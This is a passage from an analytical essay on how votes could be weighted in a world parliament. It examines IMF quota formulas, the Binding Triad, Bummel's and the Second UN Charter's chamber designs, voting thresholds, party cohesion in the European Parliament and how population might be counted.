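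The IMF uses a formula, which does not include population, to guide the size of its quotas. According to the Atlantic Council, GDP makes up 50 percent of the formula, openness to trade and payments 30 percent, the variability of a country's international receipts and capital flows 15 percent, and its reserves 5 percent. The GDP figure is a blend of 60 percent GDP at market exchange rates and 40 percent GDP at PPP. The IMF then raises the total to the power 0.95, so a country 100 times as large as another on these measures gets about 79 times the calculated share.

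The formula does not bind anyone, however, because members negotiate the actual quotas. International Intrigue's *Is the IMF ready for reform?* compares them with shares of the world economy, apparently measured at PPP:

| State | Share of world economy | IMF quota share | IMF votes | Weight under the 2020 formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15.3% | 17.4% | 16.5% | 8.3% |
| China | 18.9% | 6.4% | 6.1% | 12.0% |
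| India | 7.5% | 2.75% | 2.6% | 7.9% |

At market rates, by contrast, the United States is under-represented. The Congressional Research Service agrees, but says the country chose to let its share fall to make room for new members and reduce its financial commitment. It kept enough votes for a veto, since major IMF decisions need 85 percent of the vote and it holds 16.5 percent.

China has been under-represented in the IMF for much longer than it should have been under a system meant to follow the economy. Its share of world GDP at market rates was 3.6 percent in 2000, about a fifth of its 2024 share. GlobalCapital's *IMF must rebalance vote shares to avoid division* reports that IMF voting shares last changed under a 2010 agreement that took effect only in 2016. Under Schwartzberg's formula, recalculated regularly, China would have moved from 9.64 percent in 2010 to 11.27 percent in 2015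 and overtaken the United States. Schwartzberg (2017), in *Contribution to GTI Roundtable Global Government Revisited*, uses these figures to illustrate how rankings should change with the data.

The next increase in IMF quotas would not have helped China in any case. The Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform* notes that the increase leaves the American voting share unchanged. In November 2025 the IMF's board gave members six more months to consent to the increase, and in April the Bretton Woods Project (2026) found that the United States had still not ratified it.

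IMF members have agreed to work on a new formula, but slowly. The *Diriyah Guiding Principles*, which the IMF (2026) published in April, call for shares that better reflect the world economy, without "excessive change" in any country's share in a single review. Reforms of voting shares usually come with an increase in the IMF's resources, but in October US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the IMF has enough, according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026).

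The World Bank has a similar problem. The United States had 16.05 percent of the votes in its main lending arm in April 2026, according to the World Bank's *United States* page. Vestergaard and Wade (2025) find in *How Western states keep the lead in the World Bank* that China, India and Indonesia remain markedly under-represented after reform attempts that began in 2008.

Observers widely regard China's dissatisfaction with delays in updating voting weights as one reason why it led the creation of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in 2016, where it has 26.4 percent of the votes. A world parliament that weighted votes by economic size or budget contributions would need a formula that updates the weights automatically, because otherwise the states that stand to lose from an update would use their existing votes to delay it.

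In these bodies too, a state's share of the votes is not the same as its power over decisions. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) cites research by Dennis Leech, who found that the United States has much more power in the IMF than its share of the votes suggests. But its power falls steeply as the threshold rises, because at 85 percent many other groups of states can also block decisions.

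### The case for counting money

Schwartzberg argued mainly that an assembly that can pass binding laws and spend money needs the consent of the countries that pay for it. He could not imagine the United States, Japan and the large Western countries accepting a house based mostly on population. Without the economic term, he thought, rich countries would have too little reason to agree to any reform, though he did not claim that wealth deserves votes.

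The UN's history gives this some support. Its Economic and Social Council, which has one vote per state, was supposed to lead on economic development. Lopez-Claros and colleagues think that equal votes gave small developing countries so much influence there that the larger members took their concerns to the IMF and the World Bank instead. But those institutions also had their own money and decades of experience with crises, so the voting rule was probably not the only cause.

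Another argument for counting economic size is that a majority made up of states with small economies may be unable to carry out its decisions. GDP is at best a rough measure of this capacity. Russia's weight under the 2020 formula is 1.68 percent, less than Brazil's 1.97 percent, yet a disarmament law would achieve little without Russia, which has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals.

Schwartzberg also expected less bribery and bullying. With one vote per state, a powerful country can build a majority by bribing or threatening small states one at a time. If each of those states had 0.17 percent of the votes, the powerful country would gain less from doing so. This seems right, although he admitted that it is hard to know how often such pressure has decided important votes.

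### The case against

The most obvious objection is that people should not have more say because they are rich, and Lopez-Claros and colleagues acknowledge that it is a serious one. Schwartzberg himself recalled that most American states at first let only men with property vote. Weighting countries by GDP matches influence to personal wealth less precisely than that rule did, because it gives a poor American more influence than a rich Indian.

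The argument from consent does not fully answer this. It explains why rich countries might insist on extra votes, but their bargaining strength is not a reason to think the bargain is fair. The argument is also much more convincing for a budget than for a law against genocide, which costs a country almost no money to obey.

Lopez-Claros and colleagues worry more about incentives. The formula rewards economic growth as well as population growth, so a government that put clean air and a fairer distribution of income ahead of higher output could lose votes to one that did not. They would keep GDP only until better measures of human welfare and sustainability exist. The incentive is real but small. A country would gain only a third of a percentage point in votes for each percentage point it added to its share of world output, and governments already have much stronger reasons to want growth.

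Different economic measures may suit different subjects. For the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, Schwartzberg suggested counting population three times, the agricultural workforce and the value of agricultural production twice each, and membership once, then dividing by eight. Including the workforce gives weight to people affected by a decision, regardless of how much they can pay.

### Grading states by freedom

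Counting money in the 2004 weights favored democracies, because most rich countries were democracies, and Schwartzberg welcomed this side effect. Countries that Freedom House rated "free" held 60.7 percent of the votes under his weights, compared with 46.1 percent under equal votes. The share held by countries rated "not free" fell from 25.6 to 21.4 percent. China's growth has since undone much of this. The increase in its share of the votes from 7.7 to 12.0 percent would by itself return the "not free" share to about its level under equal votes.

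The Provisional People's Assembly graded states on freedom as part of its method, while Bummel and Schwartzberg used Freedom House's ratings only to check the results of their formulas. Such grades can change a state's share substantially. If the 2020 formula halved China's weight for lack of political freedom and rescaled all shares to total 100 percent, China's share would drop from 12.0 to 6.4 percent and the United States' would rise from 8.3 to 8.8 percent.

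Such grades are meant to address the problem of autocracies whose people have no say in who fills their seats. But a lower weight does not give those people a voice, and it leaves them with even less influence if their delegates do sometimes speak for them. Whoever awarded the grades would also control the balance of votes, and the states marked down would be unlikely to accept the judgement as neutral.

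### Counting money only when money is at stake

Bummel limits the economic count to the decisions for which the argument from consent is strongest. If a proposal in the chamber of governments has budgetary or economic significance, the states in favour must also account for two thirds of all budget contributions. The Binding Triad, a plan for three simultaneous majorities, would by contrast count contributions for every binding decision.

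Even this limited test would protect the largest payers very well. Under the 2019 to 2021 assessments, the United States and China together paid 34.0 percent of the budget, enough to block any economic measure. India, which paid 0.8 percent, would have almost no influence on that count. Much would depend on who decides which laws have "economic significance", because a law on carbon emissions or AI could easily qualify.

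## Two chambers and multiple majorities

The formulas so far combine states, people and money in a single number of seats or votes. The other way to take account of all three is to count them separately and pass a decision only if it wins every count. An assembly can do this within a single vote, by requiring a double or triple majority, or it can have two chambers that must both agree. Either way, negotiators avoid the argument over how much weight to give each factor, but decisions become harder to reach.

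### What an extra count does

Suppose that state A has 60 votes, B has 25 and C has 15, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. A can pass any proposal alone, and B and C have no voting power. If a proposal must also win a second count, in which each state has one vote and two of the three must agree, A needs the support of B or C. B and C can then block A by voting together, but they still cannot pass anything A opposes, because they have only 40 votes on the first count.

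The three states can vote in eight different ways. Four of these pass a proposal under the first rule, and three do so when two counts are required, so the proportion that pass falls from 50 to 37.5 percent. In 1971 the American sociologist James Coleman proposed this proportion as a measure of an assembly's power to act.

An extra count can never raise Coleman's measure, because a proposal that fails the original count still fails. It can therefore help a group of states block decisions they dislike, but not pass decisions they want.

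### The Binding Triad

The best-known plan of this kind for the United Nations is the Binding Triad of Richard Hudson, a journalist who had reported on the UN for 20 years. It would let the General Assembly make binding law if the states in favour were numerous enough, had enough of the world's people and paid enough of the UN's budget. Silva (1990) reports in *Binding Triad, Anyone?* that the UN would make no decisions about a country's internal affairs and would have no armed forces of its own. The World Court would settle doubtful cases. Hudson tried out the rule with working diplomats in three weekend sessions of a mock UN.

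In *Binding Triad*, Hudson wanted a system that went well beyond voting reform, one in which nations could disarm and the UN would be the top level of a world federation.

Accounts of the plan disagree about the thresholds. Schwartzberg and Silva give two-thirds majorities of states, population and contributions. Bummel gives two thirds of the states but only simple majorities of population and contributions, and the Foreign Service Journal (2006) describes simple majorities for all three. Two thirds for all three is probably the original version, because Schwartzberg cites the source closest to Hudson, a 1981 publication from Hudson's own centre.

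The thresholds determine who can block. With 2026 populations and the UN's scale of assessments for 2025 to 2027, these are the smallest groups of states that could do so if every member votes:

| Count | Threshold of two thirds | Simple majority |
|---|---|---|
| States, with one vote each | Any 65 states | Any 97 states |
| Population | India and China (35.0%) | The seven largest states (51.4%) |
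| Budget contributions | United States and China (42.0%) | United States, China, Japan and Germany (54.6%) |

No state could block a decision alone in any version. The United States comes closest, with 22.0 percent of the contributions, but it has only 4.2 percent of the population. China has 20.0 percent of the contributions and 17.1 percent of the population, while India has 1.1 percent of the contributions and 17.9 percent of the population.

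China would still have the strongest position under the two-thirds version, because it could block a decision with only one partner, either India on the population count or the United States on the contributions count. India and the United States could not block anything together, because they have only 22 percent of the people and 23 percent of the contributions.

Half of China's position is due to recent growth. In Schwartzberg's figures for 2003, China paid 1.5 percent of the budget, and the two states that could block decisions through their budget contributions were the United States and Japan. Under the same treaty text, that power would have passed from Japan to China without an amendment.

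It also matters whether the count uses assessed contributions or money paid. Like Schwartzberg, The Foreign Service Journal favours counting payments, to penalize countries that withhold their dues. The two largest contributors, the United States and China, do not pay in full and on time, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Takes Key Step to Ease Financial Crisis Fueled by US, China* (2026). If the United States paid nothing and everyone else paid in full, China's share would rise from 20.0 to 25.6 percent, and China and Japan could then block measures on the money count without the United States. Counting payments would therefore penalize the United States for withholding its dues, but it would also give more influence to China, its main rival.

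The treaty that bans nuclear tests shows how much depends on the version. By 2024 about 91 percent of UN members had ratified it, but they had only 51.8 percent of the world's people and paid 50.1 percent of the budget. If those states alone had voted for the ban, it would have very narrowly become binding under Bummel's version and the version with three simple majorities, but it would have failed under Hudson's original.

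In 2018 the General Assembly condemned the American embargo against Cuba by 189 votes to 2. The countries in favor had about 96 percent of the population and paid 77.5 percent of the budget, enough to satisfy even the strictest version of the Binding Triad. Congress would presumably think of cases like this one if a president asked it to accept the proposal.

### One bill in Bummel's legislature

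Bummel's 2018 plan spreads the counts over two chambers. Governments have one vote each in the General Assembly, and individual delegates sit in a World Parliamentary Assembly, where each country gets two seats plus a share based on population. Suppose the two chambers consider a regulation that requires every country to report disease outbreaks within two days and to pay into a fund for vaccines. It would go through these stages:

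1. Committees of the two chambers, or a joint committee, draft the text. Political groups in the parliamentary assembly can propose amendments. A group needs at least 25 delegates from three or more world regions.
2. The parliamentary assembly votes. The threshold is three quarters or four fifths, which in a house of 800 means 600 or 640 votes.
3. The General Assembly votes with the same threshold, which means 145 or 155 of its 193 members.
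4. Because the fund costs money, the governments in favour must also account for two thirds of all budget contributions.
5. National parliaments have nine months to object. The regulation takes effect unless a quarter of them do so, or 49 if every member state has one parliament.

Suppose 620 delegates and 150 governments vote for a regulation. It passes in both chambers if the threshold is three quarters and fails in both if the threshold is four fifths.

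With the lower threshold, whether the regulation passes the count by contributions depends on which 43 governments oppose it. If they include the United States but not China, they would need another 11.3 percent of the contributions to block it, which Japan and Germany together could provide. If they include both the United States and China, the regulation fails, however many other governments support it.

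If the regulation passes the money count, national parliaments could still stop it. The parliaments of the 43 opposing countries would probably object, and six more objections would then be enough to block it. These could come from countries whose governments supported the regulation but have lost control of their parliaments. After the narrowest possible win in the General Assembly, 145 to 48, a single extra parliament could defeat it. Bummel wants this stage to connect world law with national voters, but it also gives the losing side a second chance. The stage would matter less if the General Assembly needed a four-fifths majority, because at most 38 governments could have voted no and opponents would need at least 11 more parliaments.

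Neither India nor China would have a veto in the chamber that takes population into account. On the 2026 figures, they would have 152 of the 800 seats between them. Even if all their delegates voted together, they would fall 9 votes short of blocking a decision that required a four-fifths majority and 49 short of blocking one that required three quarters.

Small states can block decisions much more easily in the General Assembly. With a three-quarters threshold, the 49 smallest members could do so, with about 31 million people, or 0.4 percent of humanity. With a four-fifths threshold, the 39 smallest would be enough, with about 15 million people. Bummel presents the high thresholds as a guarantee of strong agreement, which they are, but in a chamber with equal votes they also increase the influence of the smallest countries.

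His text is not entirely clear about whether a bill must pass all these tests. In his summary, he applies the high thresholds and the count by contributions together. But in the main text he suggests three quarters or four fifths as a starting point if states cannot agree on an extra count such as contributions. The system would be much less restrictive if the high thresholds and the extra count were alternatives.

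Bummel would also charge every country 0.75 percent of its national income and limit each country's contribution to 20 percent of the budget. The limit would keep the United States from getting close to a veto on its own, but the United States and China would still have a veto together. China's economy was 17.7 percent of the world's in 2024, so the two countries would still make more than a third of the contributions.

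For laws on climate change, he suggests counting carbon dioxide emissions, either in total or per person. A count of total emissions would let the countries that emit most block limits on their own emissions. It would make compliance with any law that passed more likely, but those laws would probably be weak.

### Other designs with more than one house

The draft Constitution for the Federation of Earth, which a private association of world federalists adopted in 1977, has three houses. Districts of equal population elect the House of Peoples. The House of Nations represents countries, with one delegate for a country of fewer than 10 million people, two for a country of 10 to 100 million, and three for a larger one. Countries with fewer than 100,000 people can join with others to share a delegate. India would have three votes to Singapore's one, which is still very close to equal votes for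 states.

The third house, the House of Counsellors, is meant to speak for the good of humanity as a whole. It has 200 members, ten from each of 20 world regions. Universities and scientific academies nominate candidates, and the other two houses elect them. The counsellors mainly nominate officials and give advice. They bring expertise to a system that otherwise represents only people and countries.

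Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff would start with a much weaker second chamber that advises the General Assembly. An advisory chamber is easier to create because it can't block anything. Bummel thinks a simple majority of the General Assembly could set one up. *A World Parliamentary Assembly* assumes that members would treat its creation as an important question, which requires two thirds, and suggests that about 30 countries could instead found one by a separate treaty. But Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff expect the chamber to gain powers. Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Governance and the Emergence of Global Institutions for the 21st Century* summarizes their plan as gradually turning the chamber into one of the two houses of a world legislature. Legislation would then need its consent too.

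Bummel, Lopez-Claros and Dahl later worked with a larger group on the Global Governance Forum's *A Second United Nations Charter* (2024), the fullest recent draft. It drops the weighted votes that Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff proposed for the General Assembly in 2020. Governments keep one vote each there, and population counts only in a new Parliamentary Assembly.

The draft sets limits for that assembly and leaves the exact allocation of seats to a separate protocol. Every country gets at least two seats, and none gets more than 10 percent. The assembly has between 400 and 800 members, with no more than 600 in the first ten years. The size matters because two seats for each of 193 countries use up 386. A house of 400 would have only 14 seats left to reflect differences in population and would closely resemble a second General Assembly.

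For a house of 800, the drafters give an example in which the two largest countries have 76 seats between them, or 9.5 percent. Bummel's formula would give India and China twice as many. The example is very close to the square-root rule, which would give them 73, although the draft does not mention Penrose. The example is only an illustration, and the Forum has since drafted a protocol with its own formula, according to UNPA Campaign's *Civil society declaration on SDG16 backs a UN parliamentary body*.

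The majorities depend on the decision:

| Decision | General Assembly | Parliamentary Assembly | Extra condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override a veto in the Security Council | Two thirds | Two thirds | None |
| Adopt the budget | Two thirds | Simple majority | Six of the ten largest contributors agree |
| Make binding law | Four fifths | Four fifths | A threat to the survival of all or part of humanity |

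(The commentary on the draft gives two thirds in both chambers for the budget, which does not match the article itself.)

The budget rule counts each of the ten large contributors equally, however much it pays, so it distributes power very differently from a rule that weights them by contribution. The United States and China could not block a budget without the support of three of the other eight. Any five members of the G7 could block one, since all seven are among the ten. India is not among the ten and would have no say in this count.

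The rule for binding law is the narrowest in any of these plans. The two assemblies must first find that human survival is under urgent threat. The law may not single out countries or contradict established human rights, and the International Court of Justice can review it. The drafters describe this as a bargain in which states give up as little sovereignty as possible to avoid catastrophe. They kept the veto for a similar reason. The Global Governance Forum's *Protocols Complementary to the Second United Nations Charter* (2025) explains that abolishing it would almost certainly drive out the most powerful states.

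### Would anything pass?

The usual objection to all these systems is that they would hardly ever pass anything, and Coleman's measure appears to confirm it. If every member of the General Assembly votes by tossing a coin, a proposal that needs a simple majority of states passes half the time. A proposal that needs three simple majorities, as in the loosest version of the Binding Triad, passes about 22 percent of the time. Two thirds of the states would agree only once in about 600,000 votes, so neither of the stricter versions could pass proposals more often than that. Three quarters of the states would agree about once in 1.2 trillion votes.

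The General Assembly already needs a two-thirds majority for important decisions, and it adopts them regularly. Treating votes as coin tosses is a reasonable way to compare how rules distribute power, but a very poor way to predict how often governments will agree, because governments negotiate before they vote, drop proposals that have no chance and change the rest to win support.

A more useful test is to ask how popular a proposal has to be. Suppose that each of the 193 governments has the same chance of voting yes and decides independently of the others. The chance that the proposal passes in the General Assembly is then:

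| Chance that each government votes yes | Two thirds | Three quarters | Four fifths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 70% | 85% | 7% | 0.1% |
| 80% | over 99.9% | 96% | 50% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A high threshold therefore stops nearly every proposal with moderately broad support and almost none with very broad support. In reality, a proposal's chance of passing would rise less suddenly as support grows, because allied governments vote together.

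The money count is less predictable because two countries contribute so much of the money. If every government has an 80 percent chance of voting yes, the opponents will have more than a third of the contributions about one time in six. Adding this count to a three-quarters threshold would stop far more of these popular proposals than the threshold would alone.

So the gridlock objection holds for controversial laws but not for popular ones. Defenders of high thresholds, including Bummel, reply that controversial world laws should be hard to pass. People who dislike a national law can at least move abroad, but nobody could escape a world law that way. National governments would also have to enforce world laws, and a law that two fifths of them had opposed might go unenforced in much of the world.

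Even a four-fifths threshold would be a large step from present practice. Many international negotiations work by consensus, so a single country can hold up an agreement or water it down, and Bummel complains that the least ambitious country sets the terms. He cites an experiment in which groups shared a resource that later groups would also need. They almost always exhausted it when each person decided separately, but preserved it every time when they decided by majority vote. The experiment supports majority voting, however, while his thresholds are well above half, and a four-fifths threshold could still let the least ambitious fifth of the countries set the terms.

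The argument for requiring wide agreement is weakest where doing nothing is itself harmful. If 39 governments block a limit on emissions, the other 154 have to live with the warming. The minority has then decided for everyone, without needing wide support for its decision.

Bummel proposes two partial remedies. First, countries that want to go further could pass a law that applies only to themselves. This works for shared research but less well for emissions, where other countries would benefit without cutting their own. Second, some binding decisions would be easier to undo than to make. A joint committee of 30 members would replace the Security Council and decide by a two-thirds majority, but a simple majority in either chamber could repeal its decisions. Easy repeal makes binding decisions less risky and might persuade states to accept lower thresholds for them.

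*Voting Rules in International Organizations* treats the dilemma as a general one, since it is hard to design a rule that both allows efficient decisions and protects each member's legitimate interests. It suggests quadratic voting, in which members can buy extra votes on the matters they care about most, at a price that rises with the square of the number of votes. This would let a small country defend a vital interest without being able to block everything else. It would also favour countries with more to spend, unless all received the same budget of voting credits.

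### Schwartzberg's case against an equal-vote senate

Most plans with two chambers borrow from the United States, where states have seats by population in the House of Representatives and equal votes in the Senate. Schwartzberg argues that the model fails at world scale because populations differ much more among countries than among American states. In the first American Congress, the largest state had ten times as many seats in the House as the smallest. California now has about 67 times as many people as Wyoming, whereas India has 158,000 times as many as Tuvalu.

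Even if a senate is supposed to ignore population, the size of the gap matters because it determines how few people can block everyone else. The 26 smallest American states, enough for a majority in the Senate, have about 18 percent of the country's people, while the 97 smallest UN members, also a majority, have 3.4 percent of the world's.

This was also his main complaint about the Binding Triad. Any third of the states could block the will of countries that have most of the world's people and pay most of the UN's bills.

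He preferred two counts, neither of which gives states equal votes. Binding decisions would need two thirds of the votes under his formula, which averages population, contributions and membership. The states in favour would also need to represent a majority of the population. Membership still makes up a third of the formula, but the 65 smallest states, which together can block a two-thirds decision today, would have only about 12 percent of the votes.

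This would require an amendment to the UN Charter, so two thirds of the members would have to ratify their own loss of influence. By 2017 Schwartzberg had a version that needed no amendment. In an article for World Federalist Movement – Canada, he proposed that the General Assembly declare some of its resolutions binding when the Security Council fails to act. Such resolutions would need the usual two thirds of the states, and those states would also have to represent at least half of the world's people. He acknowledged that small states could still block resolutions they disliked. He accepted the equal-vote count he had criticized in Hudson's plan because he saw no other way to get small states to agree.

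If that count is politically unavoidable, its threshold becomes the main thing to negotiate. Bummel and the second Charter use the same high threshold in both chambers for binding law, but the two need not match. A legislature could require three quarters in the population-based chamber and a simple majority in the General Assembly. Laws would still need broad support among the world's people, and small states could still block a law together, but it would take 97 of them instead of 39 or 49.

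## Whether delegates vote by country or by party

A country's influence in an elected chamber would depend on how many seats it has and whether its delegates vote together.

Take India's 78 seats in Bummel's house of 800. In India's 2024 election, the governing alliance won 293 of the 543 seats in the lower house. If India's delegates reflected that result, 42 would come from the governing alliance and 36 from other parties. Suppose the Indian government opposes a proposal that needs a simple majority, and the other 722 delegates support it by 380 to 342:

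| How India's delegates vote | In favour | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 78 follow the government's instructions | 380 | 420 | fails |
| 42 vote against and 36 in favour | 416 | 384 | passes |

If India's 78 delegates all vote the same way, they shift the margin by 78 votes. If they split 42 to 36 along party lines, they shift it by only 6. The square-root rule assumes that each country's delegates vote together. If China's 74 delegates did so while India's split, China would shift the margin about 12 times as much as India. Indian voters would not necessarily lose by this, since the 36 delegates represent many of them, but the Indian government would, and it might try to make its delegates vote together too.

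### What European members do

The best evidence on how such delegates behave comes from the European Parliament, where members sit with like-minded parties from other countries. Hix, Noury and Roland, in *Power to the parties*, collected more than 11,500 roll-call votes, in which the Parliament records how each member voted, from 1979 to 2001. Their measure of a group's unity is

agreement = (M − ½ × (T − M)) / T,

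where T is the number of its members taking part and M is the number on the largest side (yes, no or abstain). The result is 1 if everyone votes alike and 0 if the group splits evenly three ways. If 80 of 100 members vote yes, it is 0.7. They found that the party groups became more united as the Parliament gained power, even though the groups were becoming more diverse.

Ten countries, most of them poorer and formerly communist, joined the EU in 2004. In *After Enlargement*, Hix and Noury (2008) checked whether members of the European Parliament still voted by party afterward. Any group looks united when the whole Parliament agrees, so they divided each group's agreement score by the share of all members on the winning side. The table gives some of their results for July 2004 to December 2006. The last column is a rough conversion that assumes the average winning side of 72 percent and no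 abstentions.

| Group of members | Relative cohesion | Share voting the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Greens | 1.29 | 96% |
| Socialists | 1.26 | 94% |
| Conservatives | 1.22 | 92% |
| Average party group | 1.08 | 85% |
| Average national delegation | 0.93 | 78% |
| German delegation | 0.90 | 77% |
| British delegation | 0.75 | 69% |

A member's country was therefore a poor guide to how they would vote. The average national delegation was only slightly more united than the whole Parliament, and the British delegation was less united than the whole. The 78 percent figure probably overstates national loyalty, because a delegation of five or six members will often look united by chance.

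Enlargement hardly changed the party groups' unity, but it brought out a division between richer and poorer countries on a law to open national service markets to foreign competition, which led to mass protests in several countries. Hix and Noury scored members on 81 votes about the law. Left-right ideology was by far the best predictor of a member's score, with a standardised effect of 0.60, but coming from a new member state also mattered, with an effect of 0.17. Left-wing members from the new states opposed the law less than those from the old ones. Incomes differ much more between the world's countries than between EU countries, so this kind of division would probably be stronger in a world parliament.

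These figures cover only roll-call votes, which made up about a third of the Parliament's votes, according to *Bicameralism, nationality and party cohesion in the European Parliament* (Costello and Thomson, 2014). Members may behave differently when nobody records their names. After 2009 the Parliament required roll calls for all final votes on legislation, and research reviewed in *Analysing political dynamics in the new European Parliament* (Papakostas, Blavoukos and Matsoukas, 2026) found that the older figures had understated party unity, apparently because groups had tended to ask for roll calls on the more divisive questions.

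Papakostas and colleagues studied 221 roll calls from the year after the 2024 election. They scored the distance between each pair of groups from 0 (identical voting) to 10 (complete opposition). The conservatives and liberals were 1.4 apart, the conservatives and socialists 2.4, and the socialists and the most nationalist group 6.5. Groups' views on European integration predicted these distances better than their left-right positions did (correlations of 0.82 and 0.56). A world parliament might divide similarly, between delegates who want stronger world institutions and those who defend national sovereignty, and most countries would have some of each.

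National divisions reappeared in votes on Russia. The Left group was sharply divided, the Bulgarian and Maltese socialists broke with their group, and a Lithuanian party consistently voted differently from the other nationalists. Papakostas and colleagues found that when members of one national party join different European groups, they still tend to vote alike. Members of the European Parliament therefore seem to be loyal mainly to their national parties, and the groups are united largely because those parties usually agree.

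That loyalty can turn into loyalty to a government. Costello and Thomson (2015) argue in *The European Parliament's transnational party groups are surprisingly cohesive* that members are most likely to divide along national lines when their party governs at home. If a world parliament drew its members from national parliaments, more than half of them would probably belong to governing parties, since those parties usually hold most of the seats.

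### Assemblies with weaker parties

At first, a UN Parliamentary Assembly would consist of national parliamentarians and have no power to make law. In this it would resemble two existing assemblies more than the European Parliament. One of them is the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), which has party groups and members from 46 countries. In 2019 it voted 118 to 62 to let Russia's delegates return, five years after suspending their voting rights over the annexation of Crimea. Ukraine's delegation, which included members of rival parties, walked out, and delegations from several other countries near Russia joined the protest.

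Each country sends five members to the Pan-African Parliament, whose founding protocol requires them to vote in a "personal and independent capacity". In 2021 members fought in the chamber over whether the presidency should rotate among Africa's five regions, as those from southern Africa demanded. The session ended without an election. A year later, after the African Union had backed rotation, the parliament elected a Zimbabwean as its president.

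Both disputes concerned the standing of a country or region, where national loyalty is probably strongest, so they are weak evidence of how delegates would vote on health or trade. Still, party groups would probably be weak in a new world assembly. Party groups in the European Parliament became more united as it gained power, and an assembly that only advises would give group leaders few ways to get members to vote together.

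### Seats from countries without free elections

Bummel's 2009 finding that most delegates would come from electoral democracies needs updating. The best recent data for repeating his calculation come from V-Dem, a Swedish research institute that rates countries' political systems. Its latest count, as WEXFO's *V-Dem 2026 freedom of expression under historic pressure* (2026) reports, has 87 democracies and 92 autocracies, and Democracy Without Borders gives the democracies' share of the world's population as 26 percent. With Bummel's 2018 formula, the calculation runs as follows:

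1. Remove the seven places on V-Dem's list that are not UN members, such as Taiwan and Hong Kong. This leaves 85 democracies and 87 autocracies. V-Dem does not rate the other 21 members, all of them small.
2. Give the 85 democracies two seats each, or 170.
3. Add 26 percent of the 414 seats that depend on population, or about 108.

The total is 278 of 800 seats, or 35 percent. The table compares this with the ratings that the UNPA Campaign used in the early 2010s and with two more generous ways of counting:

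| Classification | Seats from democracies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom House, early 2010s | 447 | 56% |
| V-Dem, 2026 | 278 | 35% |
| V-Dem, with all 21 unrated states as democracies | 320 | 40% |
| The same, with India as a democracy | 398 | 50% |

The first two rows exaggerate the decline because V-Dem and Freedom House use different standards, but much of the decline is real. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) shows that, by V-Dem's measure, the share of people living in autocracies rose from 50 percent in 2005 to 74 percent in 2025. Campaigners can no longer promise that most delegates would come from democracies. Even if India and every unrated state were counted as democracies, democracies would still be three seats short of a majority.

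Favouring small states gives democracies a larger share of the seats. Democracies would have about 26 percent of the seats in a strictly proportional house, but at least 44 percent if each state had one vote.

But not every delegate from an autocracy would take orders. V-Dem classifies India as an autocracy, yet its opposition parties won over 40 percent of the seats in 2024. The closed autocracies, where people cannot choose between parties in national elections for the legislature or the head of government, are a better guide to how many delegates would take instructions. Democracy Without Borders reports that more people live in them than in all the democracies together, which entitles them to at least 108 of the population seats. V-Dem's previous report listed 35 closed autocracies, a few of them outside the UN. If 30 are members, their guaranteed seats bring the total to at least 168.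 If these delegates all voted together, they would have the 161 votes needed to block a law that requires the support of four fifths of all delegates, but not the 201 needed to block one that requires three quarters.

Excluding undemocratic states from a world parliament would leave out three quarters of humanity, on V-Dem's figures. Deplano (2020) notes in *The parliament of the world?* that the UN Charter does not make democracy a condition of membership. The UNPA Campaign would admit undemocratic states as long as their delegates come from the national parliament, including any opposition there, and are not appointed by the government.

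### Safeguards and their weaknesses

According to *World Parliamentary Assembly*, Albert Einstein told the General Assembly in 1947 that government-appointed delegates have no real freedom. The proposals for protecting delegates are meant to loosen governments' control over them in several ways.

With secret ballots, a government could not easily punish a delegate for a particular vote. Bummel suggests them as protection against governments, party groups and special interests. But party leaders could no longer enforce a common line, which would weaken the groups that are supposed to replace national blocs. The European Parliament, by contrast, made roll calls compulsory for final votes on laws to be more accountable to voters. Secrecy is easier to defend in an advisory assembly than in one that makes law. It could also fail where delegates most need it, because a government that controls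 its delegates may order them to photograph their ballots.

Each country is guaranteed two seats to make room for the opposition, but this conflicts with another of Bummel's rules, that delegates chosen by a parliament should reflect the strength of its parties. Under Webster's method, the rounding method used for the proportional house, a second party needs more than a quarter of the seats in its national parliament to get one of the two delegates. Singapore's ruling party won 87 of 97 elected seats in 2025, so it would get both. The treaty would therefore have to reserve a seat for the opposition. Even this would not help in China, where the other legal parties accept the Communist Party's leadership. Tuvalu has no political parties. A government could also fill the reserved seat with a harmless opponent.

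PACE checks whether each delegation fairly represents the parties in its national parliament, but under its rules it must respect that parliament's discretion and avoid detailed analysis. This check can expose a delegation with no opposition members, but not an opposition member who takes orders from the government. The UNPA Campaign suggests also letting the assembly judge whether its members are independent. On the V-Dem figures, however, delegates from autocracies would have about 60 percent of the votes on that question. Bummel would instead send disputes over credentials to the International Court of Justice, which seems safer, although the same assembly would elect half of the court's judges.

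A ban on recalling delegates mid-term would protect their seats but not their careers or families at home. Delegates who hope to return to national politics would still need their party's approval.

Seating by political group would put delegates from different countries together, but Bummel's minimum of 25 members from three world regions is too weak to prevent groups dominated by one country. China's 74 delegates would qualify by recruiting one ally from Africa and one from Latin America. The European Parliament requires members from at least seven countries. Even there, Papakostas and colleagues describe the most nationalist group as in practice a single German party with small partners, formed largely for the funding, speaking time and committee places. A cap on any one country's share of a group would work better, but it would force some members of a large national party to sit elsewhere.

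### Who counts as population

Most seat calculations for a world parliament use UN population figures, which count residents, including children and foreigners. A treaty could base seats on the number of citizens, adults or votes cast instead, and each choice would favour different countries.

Counting citizens instead of residents would move seats from countries that receive migrants to countries that send them. Most people in the United Arab Emirates are foreigners, so in a strictly proportional house of 800 the country would get one seat if residents were counted but none if only citizens were. India, Mexico and the Philippines, which have millions of citizens abroad, would gain. People with two nationalities would count twice unless governments shared their records.

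Counting only adults would favour countries with older populations. Nigeria has about twice as many people as Japan but only about 15 percent more adults. In Bummel's house, Nigeria would drop from 14 seats to about 11, while Japan would rise from 8 to 9 or 10. Adults' votes would be more equal, but countries with many children would have less weight, even though children will live longest with the assembly's decisions.

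If the treaty allocated population seats by votes cast, China would get none until it held national elections. Other autocracies would have a reason to report voters who don't exist, and North Korea already reports turnout above 99 percent.

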